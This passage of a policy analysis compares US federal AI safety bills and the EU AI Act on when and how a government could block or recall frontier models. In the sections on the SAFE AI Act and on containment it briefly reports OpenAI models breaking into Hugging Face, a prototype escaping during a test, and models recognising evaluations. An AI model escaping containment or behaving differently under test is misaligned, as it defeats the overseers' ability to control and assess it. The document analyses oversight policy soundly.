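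Representative Ted Lieu's separate bill, also from July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers would need a way to shut down their models, and that the department could order them to use it in certain emergencies. This requirement addresses a practical problem, since the other proposals mostly assume that developers would be able to carry out an order to stop a model.

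### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. By July the sponsors had added this requirement, which narrowed the definition and brought it into line with the state laws.

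Preemption got far more attention than that change. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the discussion draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much state law. The July bill narrowed preemption to state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised autumn version does not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

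The revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models and keeps a system of independent evaluators. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. They mention no change to the casualty or damage figures. If the bill still contains those figures, they matter less than before, because a state that wanted a lower threshold could write one into its own law.

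### What a regulator could change later

Nat Purser complained that only Congress could update Anthropic's draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses about half of that complaint. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The same official would license evaluators and could revoke a licence if an evaluator's methods became obsolete. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, so it would depend less on what evaluators chose to examine.

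But the Under Secretary could not change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies and models the law covers. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation needed today, that model could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

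In rulemaking, an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues it. One advantage over a harm threshold is that a rule can describe what a developer must do. For example, a regulator might require that safeguards against biological misuse withstand 500 hours of expert attempts to break them. If they failed after 20 hours, the government could prove a violation without forecasting how many people might die. But a careful rule can take years, and the rules for frontier models would need revising almost as soon as they were finished.

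### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas he had heard. His bill goes well beyond monitoring. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any number of casualties.

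If tests cannot show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a licensing law would usually keep it off the market at the developer's expense. Anthropic's draft would usually leave the model available, so the public would bear the risk.

How well this works depends on the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal for a check before release, argues that such a check binds only "in proportion to" the capacity of the agency behind it. In that proposal, the agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. An agency without enough staff must either approve models without adequate testing or delay safe ones. The Institute also suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent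 than a new industry of private assessors.

An official with a grudge could also abuse a licensing power by leaving an application unanswered, without having to exaggerate a danger. Congress could make approval automatic after a deadline, but then an understaffed agency would approve models by default. A court-enforceable right to a prompt decision with written reasons seems the better protection.

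American developers already face something like this without a statute. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. They report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A realistic assessment of a licensing law in 2026 would therefore compare it with informal control by the White House.

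### Government standards and limits on capability

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues again mention no casualty or dollar figure, so the standards would determine when the government acts, as the threshold does in Anthropic's draft.

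Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release. The more capable of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, so a check at release would have come too late. But the prototype escaped during a test, and evaluators would still have had to test it under the SAFE AI Act, so the Act might not have prevented the escape.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. It could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Of all the proposals, this power is the furthest from a casualty threshold, because the government could act on a trend before it knew that any particular model was dangerous.

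Regulators would find it easier to limit inputs than capabilities. A company knows how much computing power it plans to use before it starts training, but it learns what a model can do only afterwards, from tests that may be too easy or that the model may recognise. However, a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models as methods improve. A workable rule would probably have to use both measures, with capability tests used to decide when the limit on inputs should change.

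The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. Tracking would not stop a model, but the government would need reliable measurements before it could set an informed limit on the rate of progress.

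The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then the law would depend on emergency orders, and its practical effect might be closer to that of the July FRONTIER Act than its intended scope suggests. It has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, while the other two bills have none.

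### The Senate's duty of care

A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It appears to be the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been negotiating since the summer. Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious bills before Congress in early December.

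A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, with no minimum number of victims. A court asks what a careful developer would have done, and it expects more as the possible harm grows or as precautions get cheaper. This standard is flexible enough to cover the attack with 40 casualties, which neither the draft nor the July House bill would cover. But it is also hard to predict, and courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt. Stan's summary does not explain how the duty would connect to the power to block a model. If breaching the duty were enough to justify an order, the power would be far broader than the one in Anthropic's draft. If "unsafe" had its own definition, the scope of the power would depend on that definition.

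### The European Union

The EU added rules for general-purpose models late in the drafting of the AI Act, after ChatGPT appeared. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to add them. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Anthropic's June framework uses the same figure, which is a tenth of the usual American threshold.

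The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. It can change the threshold as technology develops and, unlike the Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act, can lower it.

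A model that crosses the EU AI Act's threshold remains legal, but its provider must test it, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, on a large scale. It sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the danger to be imminent.

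The threshold for reporting is much lower. Serious incidents include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a single death or to serious harm to one person's health, so a suicide to which a chatbot contributed could qualify. They also include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives developers 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

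The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The law calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is up to $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of fines at the maximum rate under the July FRONTIER Act. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision normally stays in effect in the meantime.

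The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The power to order a recall was less than three months old when Anthropic's draft leaked, so there is little experience of when the Commission will use it. The "necessary and appropriate" test gives the Commission more freedom than any of the American tests that contain a number, but it also makes the Commission's decisions harder for developers to predict.

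### Where Anthropic's draft is stricter

Hashim preferred Anthropic's text to the July FRONTIER Act on company security, containment and automated AI research. The July bill has no specific provision on automated AI research, which supports his preference on that point. It would require developers to report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use, and those reports might reveal some of this research.

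The comparison is less one-sided on containment. The July House bill would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's framework requires a report of lost control only after an injury. But the House bill has little on how developers should keep a model contained. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original sponsors, wanted to add wording on containment because of the breach.

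Anthropic's draft may also cover more companies than the July bill. Under that bill, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions were adequate. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. If Anthropic's draft kept the coverage in the June framework, that developer would need a full independent evaluation. The evaluator would not need a licence, however, so there would be less assurance about who was doing the evaluation.

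The table compares how each proposal or law would let the government stop a model.

| Proposal or law | Harm figure for blocking | How near or likely | Who decides | Before release, after, or both | Can a regulator change the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 casualties, or more than $1 billion | Foreseeable and imminent | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Both | No |
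| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same | Foreseeable and material; "present or impending" | The Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders | Both, including development | Safety frameworks and evaluators, yes; the harm figures, no |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No change reported | Not reported | The federal government, with a regulator in Commerce | Not reported | No binding federal safety standards; states can go further |
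| MONITOR Act | None reported | No approval, no release | A regulator in Commerce, using independent testers | Before; later powers not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | None reported | Fails government standards, or seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary | Both, including internal use | Yes |
| Senate negotiators' draft | None reported | "Unsafe"; definition not reported | The federal government | Not reported | Not reported |
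| EU AI Act | None; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No imminence needed; "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission, with court review | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Yes, including the compute figure |
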